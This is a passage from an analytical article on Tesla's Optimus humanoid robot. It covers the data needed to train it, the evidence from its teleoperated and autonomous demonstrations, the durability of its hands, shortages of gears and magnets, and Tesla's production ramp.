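Robots built before then may not be powerful enough to run the finished software, as has already happened with Tesla's cars. Musk once thought Hardware 3, the computer before AI4, would be enough for unsupervised driving. In April 2026 he admitted it wasn't, because it has only one-eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Tesla now talks of building small factories in big cities to replace the cars' computers and cameras.

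At the December meeting, Musk said that software on Tesla's AI4 chip had become about ten times more efficient since the start of the previous year, though he had repeatedly thought the chip was near its limit. He said this was because more computing during training lets a smaller network do the same job in the car. If that works for Optimus, a delay to AI5 would matter less. But neither a new chip nor a more efficient network would provide information about how objects, such as a wet plate, feel to the touch.

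### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to quantify the shortage of robot data in *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025), published in *Science Robotics*. He estimated that one person would need about 100,000 years to read the amount of text used to train a large language model.

A simple calculation gives a similar number. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would get through 126 million words a year and finish in about 90,000 years.

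The Academy would noticeably narrow a gap of that size. If 20,000 robots each practise for 16 hours a day, every day, they produce 20,000 × 16 × 365 ≈ 117 million hours of experience a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals about 13,300 years of continuous experience. At that rate, the robots would need seven and a half years to accumulate 100,000 years of experience, while 10,000 robots would need 15.

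Sixteen hours a day is a generous assumption for a new machine. Musk himself listed wearing out after a month of use among the problems that Tesla has to prevent. If all 20,000 robots failed after a month, they would have produced less than a tenth of a year's data. Here is how the quantities compare, with the same 16-hour day for the robots:

| Source of data | Hours | Years without a break |
|---|---|---|
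| 1,000 workers filming 8 hours a day for 250 days | 2 million | 230 |
| 20,000 robots that wear out after 30 days | 9.6 million | 1,100 |
| 10,000 robots for a year | 58 million | 6,700 |
| 20,000 robots for a year | 117 million | 13,300 |
| Text for a language model, per Goldberg | 876 million | 100,000 |
| Tesla's cars for a year, at 500 years a day | 1.6 billion | 182,500 |

The last row is a reason to doubt that 100,000 years of data would be enough. Tesla's cars accumulate that much driving every 200 days, yet in December 2026 Tesla ran its driverless taxis in only eight cities, all in Texas and Florida, and driving is a much narrower skill than housework. Most of those driving hours are uneventful, and Tesla trains on only a selection of them, but the same will be true of the hours a robot spends stacking boxes.

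Goldberg also compares very different kinds of data. An hour of reading contains about 14,000 words, while an hour of robot data contains hundreds of thousands of images, most of them almost identical to the one before. Nobody knows how many hours of one are worth an hour of the other. Goldberg thinks robots will need more data than language models because physical skills are more complicated. One could equally argue that they will need less, because a vision-language-action model starts out with information about what a dishwasher is and what people use it for.

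OpenAI (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with one hand. Learning this one task took about 13,000 years of simulated experience, almost exactly what the Academy would produce in a year. The real hand then solved the cube about 60% of the time from a moderate scramble and 20% of the time from the hardest ones. The policy learned from scratch, though, while Optimus will start from human examples, which should help it avoid most of the early trial and error.

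Simulation can produce the hours of practice, but Goldberg says how useful they are depends on the skill. Simulated practice has worked very well for walking, running and somersaults, but less well for handling objects.

Video is just as plentiful. YouTube users have uploaded about 500 hours every minute in recent years, or 30,000 years of video a year. Only a small part shows hands doing something useful from a good angle, but even 1% would be 300 years of video annually. Goldberg objects that video doesn't give a robot the three-dimensional movements it has to make.

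His own remedy is to use conventional engineering to make robots good enough to do one job for money, then collect data as they work. His examples are Waymo's driverless taxis and the parcel-sorting robots of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Musk's plan for Optimus partly follows this route, since he said in April that the robot would start with simple skills in Tesla's factories and build on them. But the Academy would have thousands of robots practising before they do any paid work, which only a company with a lot of cash can afford.

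### Can a robot learn touch from video?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks much of this effort focuses on the wrong kind of data. Brooks used to run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that videos of people can't teach a robot to use its hands well. He said both Tesla and its rival Figure use this method.

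Brooks points out that the engineers behind machine learning's great successes in speech recognition, image recognition and language models first put the data into a form that suited the network. People usually credit these successes to large networks and lots of data, but the engineers could also draw on decades of work on recording sound, images and text for human use. There is no such tradition for touch. No standard device records what a hand feels, and nobody can store the sensation and play it back.

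Brooks then argues that skilled hands depend on touch much more than people notice. The smooth skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He describes an experiment by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in about seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she can still see and her muscles still work, but she fumbles and takes about four times as long. A video of the seven-second attempt would not record any of the touch signals she relied on.

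A surprising amount of delicate work may be possible by sight alone. For more than two decades, surgeons operated with da Vinci robots that gave them almost no sense of force, and they learned to judge the tension in a thread by looking at the tissue. A network could learn to use the same visual signs, but the surgeons had a lifetime of experience with their own hands to help them interpret what they saw.

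Tesla's prototypes have had touch sensors in their fingers since 2023, so a robot practising in the Academy would record contact as well as images, although its sensors are far cruder than skin. Brooks's argument is strong against learning dexterity from video alone, but much weaker if the robot starts with video and then practises.

Companies have also tested how far more data gets them. Generalist AI, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, described its model *GEN-0* in November 2025. It had 270,000 hours of people and robots handling real objects, which is about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. The company trained models of different sizes on different amounts of this data and measured how well they predicted the next movement on recordings they had not seen. The error fell along a power law, so that approximately

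error = *c* × *D*^(−α)

where *D* is the amount of data and *c* and α are constants. This is the pattern that persuaded language-model companies to spend billions on larger training runs, because it lets them predict what more data will buy. How good the news is depends on α. To halve the error, a company must multiply its data by 2^(1/α). If α is 0.3, that is a factor of ten. If it is 0.1, the factor is about a thousand.

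Model size also affected whether more data helped. Models with a billion weights eventually stopped improving, while those with seven billion or more continued to improve. If the same holds for Optimus, the onboard chip limits how much the robot can gain from the Academy, because it limits the size of the model the robot can run. This is perhaps the best technical reason for Tesla to want the AI5 chip.

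Generalist's next model was better at physical tasks, which a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee. The company published *GEN-1* in April 2026, after expanding its data to more than half a million hours, most of it from people wearing cheap recording devices. With about one hour of robot data for each task, the new model succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 64% for earlier models, and worked about three times as fast. The tasks included folding boxes and servicing a robot vacuum cleaner.

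These results are evidence against the broad version of Brooks's claim, that recordings of people can't produce skilled handling without a detailed record of touch. They are weaker evidence against the narrow version. Generalist chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and its robots mostly used simple two-fingered grippers, which are easier to control than a hand like Optimus's. A device worn on the hand also records movement more precisely than a helmet camera.

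*EgoScale* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and several universities, provides better evidence for helmet-style video. They trained a model on 20,854 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint, with estimates of the hand movements, and then added a small amount of matched human and robot data. Prediction error again fell steadily as the hours increased, and it was a good predictor of the real robot's performance. The video training raised the success rate of a robot hand with 22 independently moving joints by 54% on average. This method is close to the plan Kovac described for Optimus.

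*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a paper from Physical Intelligence, found that human video becomes useful only once a model has trained on enough robot data. Each model received robot recordings of one version of a task and human videos of another. For example, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, and only the human videos showed people sorting them by colour. Models with little earlier robot training gained almost nothing from the videos. For models trained on many different robots and tasks, the videos nearly doubled performance on the versions that only people had demonstrated. The Academy's robot data and the helmet videos could therefore make each other more valuable, and Tesla's huge supply of human video may be of little use until its model has trained on enough robot data.

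The variety of that robot data matters more than the number of hours. Physical Intelligence trained its *π₀.₅* model (2025) with only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes, alongside a lot of other data. The robot performed better in unfamiliar homes as the number of homes in the training set increased. With around 100 homes, it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test home itself. Its successor *π₀.₇* (2026) used an air fryer while a person talked it through the steps, although only two loosely related episodes in its training data included an air fryer.

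At full size, the Academy would take less than two days to produce half a million hours of practice, as much as Generalist's entire collection in April. No start-up could match that pace. But 20,000 robots sorting the same parts in the same building would add little after the first few weeks, and Tesla has not said how many different rooms, objects and tasks the Academy will have.

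## What Optimus has been shown to do

In nearly every public demonstration of Optimus since 2022, Tesla had either set up the task in advance or had a person controlling the robot, and it often didn't say which. The public has rarely seen the robot handle unfamiliar situations, which is what its training is meant to make possible.

### The first prototype and the battery cells

Tesla first showed a working prototype in Palo Alto on 30 September 2022. The robot walked slowly onto the stage, waved and did a few dance moves, and Musk said it had never done this without a tether. Staff wheeled out a second, sleeker robot because it couldn't walk yet. Tesla also played videos of the first robot watering plants, carrying a box and lifting a metal bar in a factory. Its engineers said they had recorded a person making a movement, converted it to the robot's joints and let software adjust the movement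 to the position of the object. This method doesn't require a remote operator, but someone has to record each movement beforehand.

In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers spotted a gloved hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's hand. Musk added that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously.

The battery-cell videos of May 2024 are better evidence. Optimus stood at a conveyor, picked up Tesla's 4680 cells (cylinders about the size of a small drinks can) and pushed them into the slots of a tray. Kovac wrote that a single neural network running on the robot turned camera images and joint readings directly into movements. In one clip the robot missed a slot and corrected itself, which a fixed script wouldn't do. Tesla was open about using teleoperation to collect the training data, and showed the operators in their headsets. Without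 giving numbers, Kovac said the robot was still a little slow but was making fewer mistakes over time.

So Optimus very probably sorted those cells by itself. But the cells were identical and arrived in the same place every time, and ordinary factory machines have done that kind of job for decades.

### Parties, household videos and a fall

On 10 October 2024 Tesla invited guests to "We, Robot", an event at a film studio near Los Angeles. Several Optimus robots danced, poured drinks, played rock-paper-scissors and held conversations. Their different voices and almost instant replies suggested that humans were operating them, and when a guest asked a robot barman about it, the robot confirmed on camera that a human was assisting. Bloomberg reported a few days later that the robots had walked using their own software while Tesla staff controlled many of the interactions remotely.

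Remember Who Did What, a Japanese site that catalogues corporate controversies, reports that investors and analysts called the show misleading. It also reports that an Nvidia executive defended it, because he thought remote control was difficult in itself and a step towards autonomy. He had a point about the hardware, since if an operator can make the robot pour a drink, its motors and fingers are good enough for that task. Only the policy, the software that would choose the robot's movements without an operator, is missing, but that is the part that matters for a claim about general intelligence.

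Kovac's video of May 2025 showed the widest range of skills. Optimus dropped rubbish into a bin, swept a table with a brush and dustpan, tore off a paper towel, stirred a pot, vacuumed, closed a curtain and put a car part on a trolley. Kovac said one network did all of this on request, which would mean nobody was controlling the robot. His word is the only evidence for this, though nothing in the video contradicts it. Tesla had trained the robot on these tasks, and Kovac didn't say how many attempts each one had taken.

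Tesla also released clips that year of Optimus dancing and practising kung fu, and Musk said the kung fu was AI, not remote control. The clips show that the robot has good balance, but it didn't have to handle anything unfamiliar in them.

Optimus was clumsier in a clip from September 2025, but that clip may be more informative because someone outside Tesla made the request. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, asked an Optimus where he could get a Coke. The robot's voice replied that it had no real-time information and offered to take him to the kitchen. After an awkward pause, Musk suggested giving it more room, and it set off very slowly.

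In early December 2025, an Optimus handing out bottles of water at a Tesla showroom in Miami knocked several of them over, raised both hands to its face and toppled backwards. People make the same gesture when they pull off a virtual-reality headset, which Optimus doesn't wear, so most viewers concluded that an operator had taken off the headset without disconnecting first. A policy trained on teleoperation recordings could in principle have copied the gesture from the end of a recording, but engineers normally cut such moments out, and a live operator is much more likely. Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) also says that even simple public tasks, such as handing out water, relied heavily on teleoperation.

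Tesla most recently showed Optimus publicly at Battersea Power Station in London on 5 and 6 December 2026, inviting visitors to take a selfie with it. According to Modern Robotics' *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026), which relied on other sites' reports, the robot waved and handled objects on a table. The reports don't establish whether anyone was controlling it. The robot was reportedly a V2.5, the generation before V3, which is now in production, so a poor performance would be weak evidence against V3.

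### Work in Tesla's factories

Daily factory work would be more convincing evidence of what Optimus can do than an appearance at a party. In June 2024 Tesla's official account said that two of the robots were "performing tasks in the factory autonomously", and Musk told shareholders that he expected a thousand or more in Tesla's factories in 2025.

Musk went further on the January 2025 earnings call. He said the internal plan was for roughly 10,000 robots that year, though Fortune (2025) summarised the aim as several thousand. He said he was confident that those several thousand would "do useful things" by the end of the year.

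A year later a questioner asked how many robots were performing production tasks and how they had affected output. Musk didn't give a number. He replied that Optimus was still in research and development, that it had done "some basic tasks in the factory" and that "it's not in usage in our factories in a material way" (*Q4 2025 Tesla Inc Earnings Call*). The robots were there mainly to learn, and Tesla retired the older ones as it built new versions.

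Electrek took this to mean that no robots were doing useful work. Musk's wording was a little softer, and his June 2024 claim may well have been true, because two robots sorting cells are performing a task. His January 2025 forecast can't be defended in the same way. As Electrek pointed out, it was a near-term statement about his own company's operations, which he was very well placed to know about. He wrote his post about AGI five weeks after withdrawing that forecast.

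By September 2026 Tesla had much better robots and far more of them. The Information found that most were used for testing, training and collecting data. Some worked in the factories, but only in tightly controlled areas with people supervising, and Tesla had programmed them for specific tasks. Lambert (2026) reported these findings in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* and concluded from them that the robots couldn't yet handle generalised tasks. The V3 robots Tesla is now building also aren't the version it intends to sell, which must pass stricter tests of durability and reliability.

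"Programmed" here could mean that engineers wrote out the movements or that they trained a neural network on a single job. A trained network would be closer to what Tesla needs, because Tesla could add more jobs to it. Either way, a foreman could not walk up to the robot and give it a new job.

IIoT World, a trade site that used AI tools to compile its article, lists the jobs as sorting cells, moving parts between stations, gathering parts into kits, inspecting quality, and picking up and placing objects. These are reasonable first jobs for a humanoid, but they all involve known objects in a known building, and some rivals have already published operating hours for similar work.

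Optimus robots have progressed since January from only learning to doing narrow jobs. Outsiders can't tell how much this work is worth, because supervising a robot can easily take more of people's time than the robot saves.

### Why a demonstration proves so little

On the July 2026 earnings call, Musk dismissed the impressive robot videos on the internet as either scripted or steered by a person. He said that no humanoid could yet handle general tasks and promised that Optimus would be the first. By his own account, then, Optimus still could not do so four months after his post. At the shareholder meeting in December, he said that demonstrations were relatively easy, and that the hard part was getting the robot to work reliably for a long time in a real setting without engineers looking after it (史, 2026, *特斯拉股东会实录*).

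The simplest problem with a video is that its maker chooses which attempt to publish. If a robot succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A robot that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, and its maker can publish a clip of that success without faking anything.

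A live demonstration avoids this problem but usually includes too few attempts to show how reliable the robot is. If Optimus made ten cups of coffee in a row without a mistake, that wouldn't rule out a success rate of only about 74% by the usual statistical standard, because a robot with that rate would still make ten good cups in a row about one time in twenty. Ruling out every rate below 99% would take about 300 attempts without a failure.

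A robot that made 300 perfect cups in one kitchen would have shown little about its generality. A test has to vary the conditions that the robot is claimed to handle. If the claim is about unfamiliar homes, the number of homes matters more than the number of cups. If it is about new tasks, someone other than the manufacturer has to choose them after training has ended.

People are also bad at judging machines from a short performance. Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that robots can learn touch from video, has warned about this for years. We can safely assume that a person who can stir a pot can also pour from it, turn down the heat and notice that it's burning, but a robot that stirs a pot may be able to do none of these things, and a video of it stirring doesn't show whether it can.

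To produce good evidence, therefore, testers might take the robot to 30 homes that Tesla did not choose, make ten requests in each, and publish all 300 results, including the failures. They would say which requests resembled the training data and confirm that nobody was controlling the robot remotely. This standard is reasonable. In 2025 the Toyota Research Institute evaluated its robot policies with about 1,800 real-world attempts, without letting the people running the comparisons know which policy was in use.

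For factory work, the most useful figure is probably the time between human interventions. If a robot needs two minutes of help after every ten minutes of work, one attendant can look after at most six robots. If it needs the same help after every hour of work, the limit is 31. In practice the limits are lower, because several robots can need help at once. 易 made a similar point about the gap between a few impressive demonstrations and thousands of hours of continuous factory work.

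Tesla has published no success rates for Optimus on unseen tasks, and IIoT World found no figures for its uptime, cycle times or error rates. Companies have reasons to withhold such figures, especially while the design is still changing. But Tesla readily publishes figures for its driverless taxis, such as miles driven, when they look good. If Optimus were already succeeding at most of the new tasks its engineers gave it, Musk would presumably have mentioned it, so his silence is mild evidence that it isn't.

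### The video that Musk promised

On the earnings call of 21 October 2026, Musk promised a video "within a month or two", in Lambert's paraphrase, of Optimus doing tasks that aren't pre-programmed. He complained that many humanoid demonstrations looked impressive but ran scripted routines that would fail in the real world.

Four weeks later, the demonstration was still a month or two away. IT之家's *马斯克：预计未来12-18个月Optimus人形机器人能做家务劳动* (2026) reported that Musk told an interviewer on 19 November that Tesla would hold the demonstration once it was real enough, and that people would then see how the robot behaves when they interact with it in daily life. A humanoid robotics conference in California on 1 and 2 December also scheduled a live demonstration of V3, but a slot at a trade event is not what Musk had described.

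By 6 December the video had not appeared. It wasn't late yet, since two months from the October call ends on 21 December.

Tesla and Musk's AI business did show something new that week: "Groktimus", a combination of Tesla's vision technology and Grok that is easily confused with Optimus because of its name. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) describes a live session in which Groktimus controlled a computer and played games. This could eventually help a robot that has to use a touchscreen, but the session involved no robot body and didn't test the handling of physical objects.

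When the video does come out, it could fulfil Musk's promise of "not pre-programmed" behaviour without showing that Optimus can generalise. A policy that has practised loading one dishwasher 5,000 times isn't pre-programmed in the usual sense, because nobody wrote down its movements, so a video of it loading that same dishwasher would qualify. The video would be much stronger evidence if it had no cuts, if outsiders made up the requests on the spot, and if Tesla disclosed what the robot had trained on and the number of attempts left out of the video.

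### How Optimus does on the physical tests

None of the public demonstrations comes close to passing the tests that need hands:

| Test | Closest public showing | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wozniak's coffee test | Serving drinks in 2024, with human help | No known attempt |
| Marcus's competent cook | Stirring a pot in May 2025 | No known attempt |
| The Metaculus model car | Putting battery cells in a tray | No known attempt |
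| Wang and Sun's five levels | Cell sorting, and household tasks on request | Level 1 at best for reliability, with signs of level 2 |

Cell sorting alone would put Optimus at level 1 if it could do the job reliably, which Tesla has not demonstrated. Kovac's video is some evidence for level 2, because one network handled several kinds of request. No public evidence supports level 4, which Musk's claim requires, because Tesla has not shown any task that outsiders could confirm was new to the robot.

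There is decent evidence that Optimus can do some tasks without a remote operator, which is part of the fourth of the six conditions for the claim. Nobody outside Tesla can check its success rate, and it hasn't cooked a meal in a stranger's home.

Musk doesn't think it is ready to do so either. In the November interview, he said that Optimus should be able to take out the rubbish, wash the dishes and put them away in another 12 to 18 months, which means November 2027 at the earliest.

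## The hands, the parts and the factory

Washing dishes takes good hands as well as good training, and Tesla has had more trouble with the hands than with any other part of Optimus. They held up assembly in 2025 and were still breaking in the autumn of 2026. A robot with a broken hand also can't practise, which affects its training.

### How the hand works

Most of the muscles that let a person grip hard are in the forearm. They pull on tendons that run through the wrist to the finger bones. Tesla copied this arrangement in a hand it showed in November 2024. Electric motors in the robot's forearm curl the fingers by pulling thin cables, which engineers also call tendons. In any hand of this type, a spring or an opposing cable has to straighten the finger.

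A hand needs a lot of motors, and the forearm has room for bigger ones than a finger does. A mechanism's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. An elbow that only bends has one. According to The Information's *Why Hands Are a Handful for Tesla's Humanoid Robots* (2025), a human hand and wrist together have about 27, while a robot arm with seven is considered fairly agile. Tesla's 2024 hand had 22, twice as many as its predecessor, with three more in the wrist and forearm.

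Each extra joint needs its own motor or has to share one with its neighbours, and the motors have to be strong. Suppose the robot pinches something with a force *F* at the tip of a finger of length *L*, and the cable passes the knuckle at a distance *r* from its centre. The tension in the cable is then

*T* = *F* × *L* / *r*

A firm human pinch is about 50 newtons. To match it, a robot finger 80 millimetres long, pulled by a cable 10 millimetres from the centre of the knuckle, needs 400 newtons of tension in the cable, about the weight of a 40-kilogram sack. This is why a robot can be strong and still be bad with its hands. According to The Information, the humanoid made by the start-up Foundation could carry 45 pounds but couldn't pinch a bottle cap hard enough to unscrew it.

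The cables also make it harder to grip gently. A motor's current roughly indicates how hard it is pulling, but friction along the cable hides small forces, so readings from the forearm motors can't reliably show whether the hand is holding an egg or crushing it. Sensors under the skin of the fingertips measure the contact directly. When Tesla showed the 2024 hand, Kovac wrote that his team still had to add more touch sensing, refine the control through the cables and make the forearm lighter. In the accompanying video, a person controlled the robot as it caught a tennis ball.

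### Why the hand wears out

Fingertips have to be soft, because a soft surface spreads around an object and holds it with less force. Soft materials wear away, and a robot's touch sensors lie just underneath.

At the shareholder meeting of 3 December 2026, Musk pointed out that a human hand, unlike a robot's, can repair itself to some extent, 东方财富网 reported. A cook's skin grows back after a burn and thickens where the knife handle rubs. When Optimus wears through a fingertip, someone has to replace it.

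A robot that grasps an object every ten seconds for 16 hours a day makes 5,760 grasps a day, or about 2.1 million a year. Each grasp bends the cables around their guides and rubs the fingertips against the object. A hand that failed after a month would have lasted only about 170,000 grasps.

Most of the obvious fixes make the hand work less well. Thicker skin lasts longer but makes the finger less sensitive to touch. A thicker cable is less likely to snap but is stiffer and creates more friction. A stronger motor adds weight to the forearm, which the shoulder has to lift. Musk told the shareholders that Tesla had to solve dexterity and durability together, according to 史.

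Many robotics companies avoid all this by fitting simple pincers. Some roboticists think that copying the human body is a mistake in general. CNN's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) quoted RJ Scaringe, chief executive of the electric-car maker Rivian, who said that people evolved their shape for reasons that have nothing to do with "manufacturing or working inside of a plant". Scaringe also chairs Mind Robotics, which builds factory robots, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but he is probably right about many factory jobs. A robot that moves boxes all day doesn't need 22 degrees of freedom in each hand, and wheels are cheaper than legs.

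Musk's claim is about a general robot in human form, and a house is full of taps, zips and bottle caps made for fingers. Tesla could build more robots sooner if it gave Optimus pincers instead of hands, but those robots could practise fewer of the tasks that a general robot has to do.

### The halt of 2025

Tesla originally planned to build at least 5,000 robots in 2025 but fell far short. That October, The Information reported that mostly complete robots were sitting unused at a Tesla facility because they had no hands or lower forearms. According to TrendForce's summary of the reporting, *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly* (2025), Tesla had recognised the problem with the hands and arms in the summer, cut its 2025 goal to 2,000 and temporarily stopped assembly, and it had no clear date for finishing the robots.

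These details come from unnamed insiders, but they fit what Musk said in public. On an earnings call that same month, he called the hand and forearm the robot's biggest engineering challenge. In July, TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, had also picked up signs of a halt from China's supply chain. It thought the main problems were short battery life and getting the hardware and software to work together, and it considered the joint motors and gears too inefficient. So the hand was probably the worst of several problems in 2025.

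The halt shows the risk of building robots before the design is finished. Tesla could make bodies faster than hands, and a body without hands is of little use for learning to clear a table. If the older forearms don't fit a new hand, the stockpile becomes scrap or spare parts.

By September 2026 Tesla was fitting hands to several hundred robots a week, which was clear progress from a year earlier, when it had no hands to fit. But the hands broke easily, and Lambert, citing The Information, also described misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that couldn't maintain quality at higher volumes. Musk still named the hands as a problem in October. Tesla hasn't published how long a hand lasts, which is perhaps the most useful single number it could give about the robot's body.

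Durability also determines how much of the factory's output would go into repairs. If 20,000 robots were practising in the Optimus Academy and each hand lasted a month, Tesla would need 40,000 replacement hands a month, or about 9,300 a week. A factory building 1,000 new robots a week would need only 2,000 hands for them. If each hand lasted a year, Tesla would need fewer than 800 replacements a week.

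### Ten thousand new parts

A company building an electric car can buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from firms that have made them for decades. Musk has told investors that Optimus has no such supply chain, so Tesla has to make each part itself or teach a supplier to make it. He has said the robot has about 10,000 different parts, nearly all of them newly designed.

Musk concludes that Optimus will be the hardest Tesla product yet to scale up, because the difficulty grows with the number of new parts and one late part can stop the whole line. In December he said that getting into production was at least ten times as hard as designing the prototype. Asked on an earnings call when production would start, he said he had to "inject some reality into the situation" and explained at length why setting up a line takes time. In *Elon Musk Strikes Unusually Cautious Tone on Tesla Call*, Wayt found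 this out of character.

Quality is as much of a problem as delivery. If a robot has *n* parts and each is faulty with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that the robot has no faulty part is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a robot has 10,000 parts and one part in every 10,000 is faulty, only 37% of robots would be free of faults. At one fault in 100,000 the figure is 90%, and at one in a million it is 99%. The real figures are better because inspectors catch many bad parts before assembly and many faults are harmless. Carmakers have the same problem, but most of their suppliers have had years to remove the faults.

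#### Fourteen million gears

An electric motor works best when it spins fast with little force, but a robot's shoulder has to turn slowly with a lot of force. Many robot joints therefore contain a **harmonic reducer**, a compact gear that trades speed for force.

It has three main pieces. The motor turns an oval plug, which sits inside a thin steel cup with teeth around the outside. The plug bends the cup into an oval, so that its teeth mesh with a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. The ring has slightly more teeth than the cup, usually two more. Each time the plug goes round once, the cup slips back by those two teeth, so the reduction is

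teeth on the cup / (teeth on the ring − teeth on the cup)

With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, the reduction ratio is 200 / 2 = 100. A motor at 3,000 turns a minute moves the joint at 30 turns a minute, with nearly 100 times the turning force. The mechanism is small and has almost no play, so robot makers like it. But the steel cup bends twice in every turn of the motor, 6,000 times a minute in this example, so it needs excellent steel and very precise teeth.

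A million robots would need about 14 million of these reducers, roughly six times what the world now makes in a year, according to 肖's *马斯克重磅表态* (2026). 量子位's *特斯拉机器人明年交付* (2026) presented the figure as part of Musk's own explanation. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reported instead that a questioner raised the gear shortage and that Musk, without naming any suppliers, replied that Tesla was inventing new ways to make gears.

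If the figures are right, the world makes about 2.3 million harmonic reducers a year. That is enough for some 167,000 robots if Tesla buys all of them and the makers of factory robots get none. Building 1,000 robots a week would use 728,000 reducers a year, or 31% of world output, so the shortage would affect Tesla long before it approached a million robots.

Tesla has chosen to make its own parts. Musk said that some of its new gear-cutting methods were more than ten times as efficient as existing ones while remaining accurate to micrometres, and that a team of automation engineers in Germany played an important part in the work, 史 reported. No outsider has confirmed the tenfold improvement. Tesla also builds nearly all the production equipment itself, according to 凤凰网.

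A sixfold shortage could be temporary. World production of lithium-ion batteries grew more than sixfold in the 2010s, once carmakers wanted them, and Tesla did a lot to cause that growth. The factories to make 14 million harmonic reducers don't exist because nobody has needed that many before. But building them takes years, and Tesla is aiming for the end of 2027.

Musk also said that today's chip suppliers couldn't support Optimus in the long run. His remedy, a huge chip factory in Texas called Terafab, isn't due to reach volume production until late 2028. Chips are probably a less urgent problem than gears. Tesla already puts its own AI computer into about 1.65 million vehicles a year, so it should be able to get enough of them for its first million robots.

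#### The reliance on China

Many of the suppliers that could fill the gap are Chinese. Chinese media have for years linked Sanhua and Tuopu to the motor units in Optimus's joints, although Tesla rarely confirms its suppliers. China also makes around 90% of the world's strongest permanent magnets, which Optimus needs for its motors. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for some of these magnets. Musk told investors that month that the requirement had affected Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use.

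Tesla could design motors that use weaker magnets, but they would be larger and heavier, and a forearm packed with motors has little room for them. It could also buy from suppliers outside China, but Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for one Optimus would cost about $131,000 without Chinese suppliers, compared with $46,000 with them.

Tesla's dependence on Chinese suppliers is awkward because several of its strongest competitors are also Chinese and are close to the same suppliers. A factory in Shenzhen that needs a modified gear can often get one within days. Making parts in-house protects Tesla against export controls, but at first it is slower than buying them from an experienced supplier.

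### From a few dozen a week to a million a year

Tesla built only a few hundred robots in 2025, an average of fewer than ten a week. Lambert, citing The Information, reported that it built a few dozen a week during small-batch testing in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week by August. Managers wanted an automated line that could build more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000 a week.

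The last column of this table is based on 14 reducers per robot, with "a few dozen" taken as 36 and "several hundred" as 350. World output is about 45,000 reducers a week.

| Period | Robots a week | Built or planned | Reducers a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, average | Fewer than 10 | Built | About 100 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | A few dozen | Built | About 500 |
| August 2026 | Several hundred | Built | About 5,000 |
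| End of 2026 | More than 1,000 | Planned | More than 14,000 |
| No date | About 20,000 | Planned | About 280,000 |

Twenty thousand robots a week is about a million a year, the rate Tesla designed the Fremont line to reach. At that rate, the line would have to finish a robot every 32 seconds, day and night.

Tesla's own published figures show much less. Its third-quarter report, published on 21 October 2026, gave the installed annual capacity of its car lines: more than 950,000 for the Model 3 and Model Y in Shanghai, more than 550,000 for the same cars at Fremont, and more than 125,000 each for the Cybertruck and the driverless Cybercab in Texas (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*). For Optimus, Tesla listed the status as "early ramp" and put a dash in place of a capacity figure, as Hale (2026) pointed out in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*.

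The line may be running despite the dash. A capacity figure would mean little while the line is still changing, and Tesla may not want its competitors to know it. But the counts for 2026 all trace back to one news organisation's unnamed sources, and Tesla hasn't published a number that would confirm them.

On the earnings call that day, Musk said that Tesla had started "early production" and had installed the "vast majority" of the line's equipment, and that reaching a rate of a million robots a year would probably take "a year, maybe longer". From 350 robots a week, that would be a more than fiftyfold increase. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, added that Tesla was still working through different configurations of the line.

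Tesla has managed an increase like that before. It built 260 Model 3 cars in the third quarter of 2017 and about 5,000 in the last week of June 2018, roughly six months later than Musk had planned. In between, he admitted that Tesla had automated too much of the factory, and workers assembled some of the cars in a tent. The Model 3 was much easier to scale up, though, because it was a finished design with many ordinary parts, whereas Tesla doesn't intend to sell the version of Optimus it is building now.

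Musk was a little more cautious in December. He expected a "very useful" robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, but did not promise to be making a million a year by then. Hale noted that Musk had given the same date in October and that he gave no number of robots. Without a number, "at scale" could mean 1,000 a week or 10,000.

Deliveries to customers outside Tesla should begin around the end of 2027. According to 凤凰网, the first robots would do dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work, and robots would move into homes as production grew. Musk also told the audience that his friends might have an Optimus in about a year. Both timelines could be right, since putting a few robots in the homes of Musk's friends, with engineers on call, is very different from selling them to the public.

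Tesla has meanwhile begun building a second robot factory, in Austin, with a planned capacity far above Fremont's. Starting early makes sense because a factory takes years to finish, but Tesla is spending money on the second before showing that it can make a durable hand at the first.

### How far production bears on AGI

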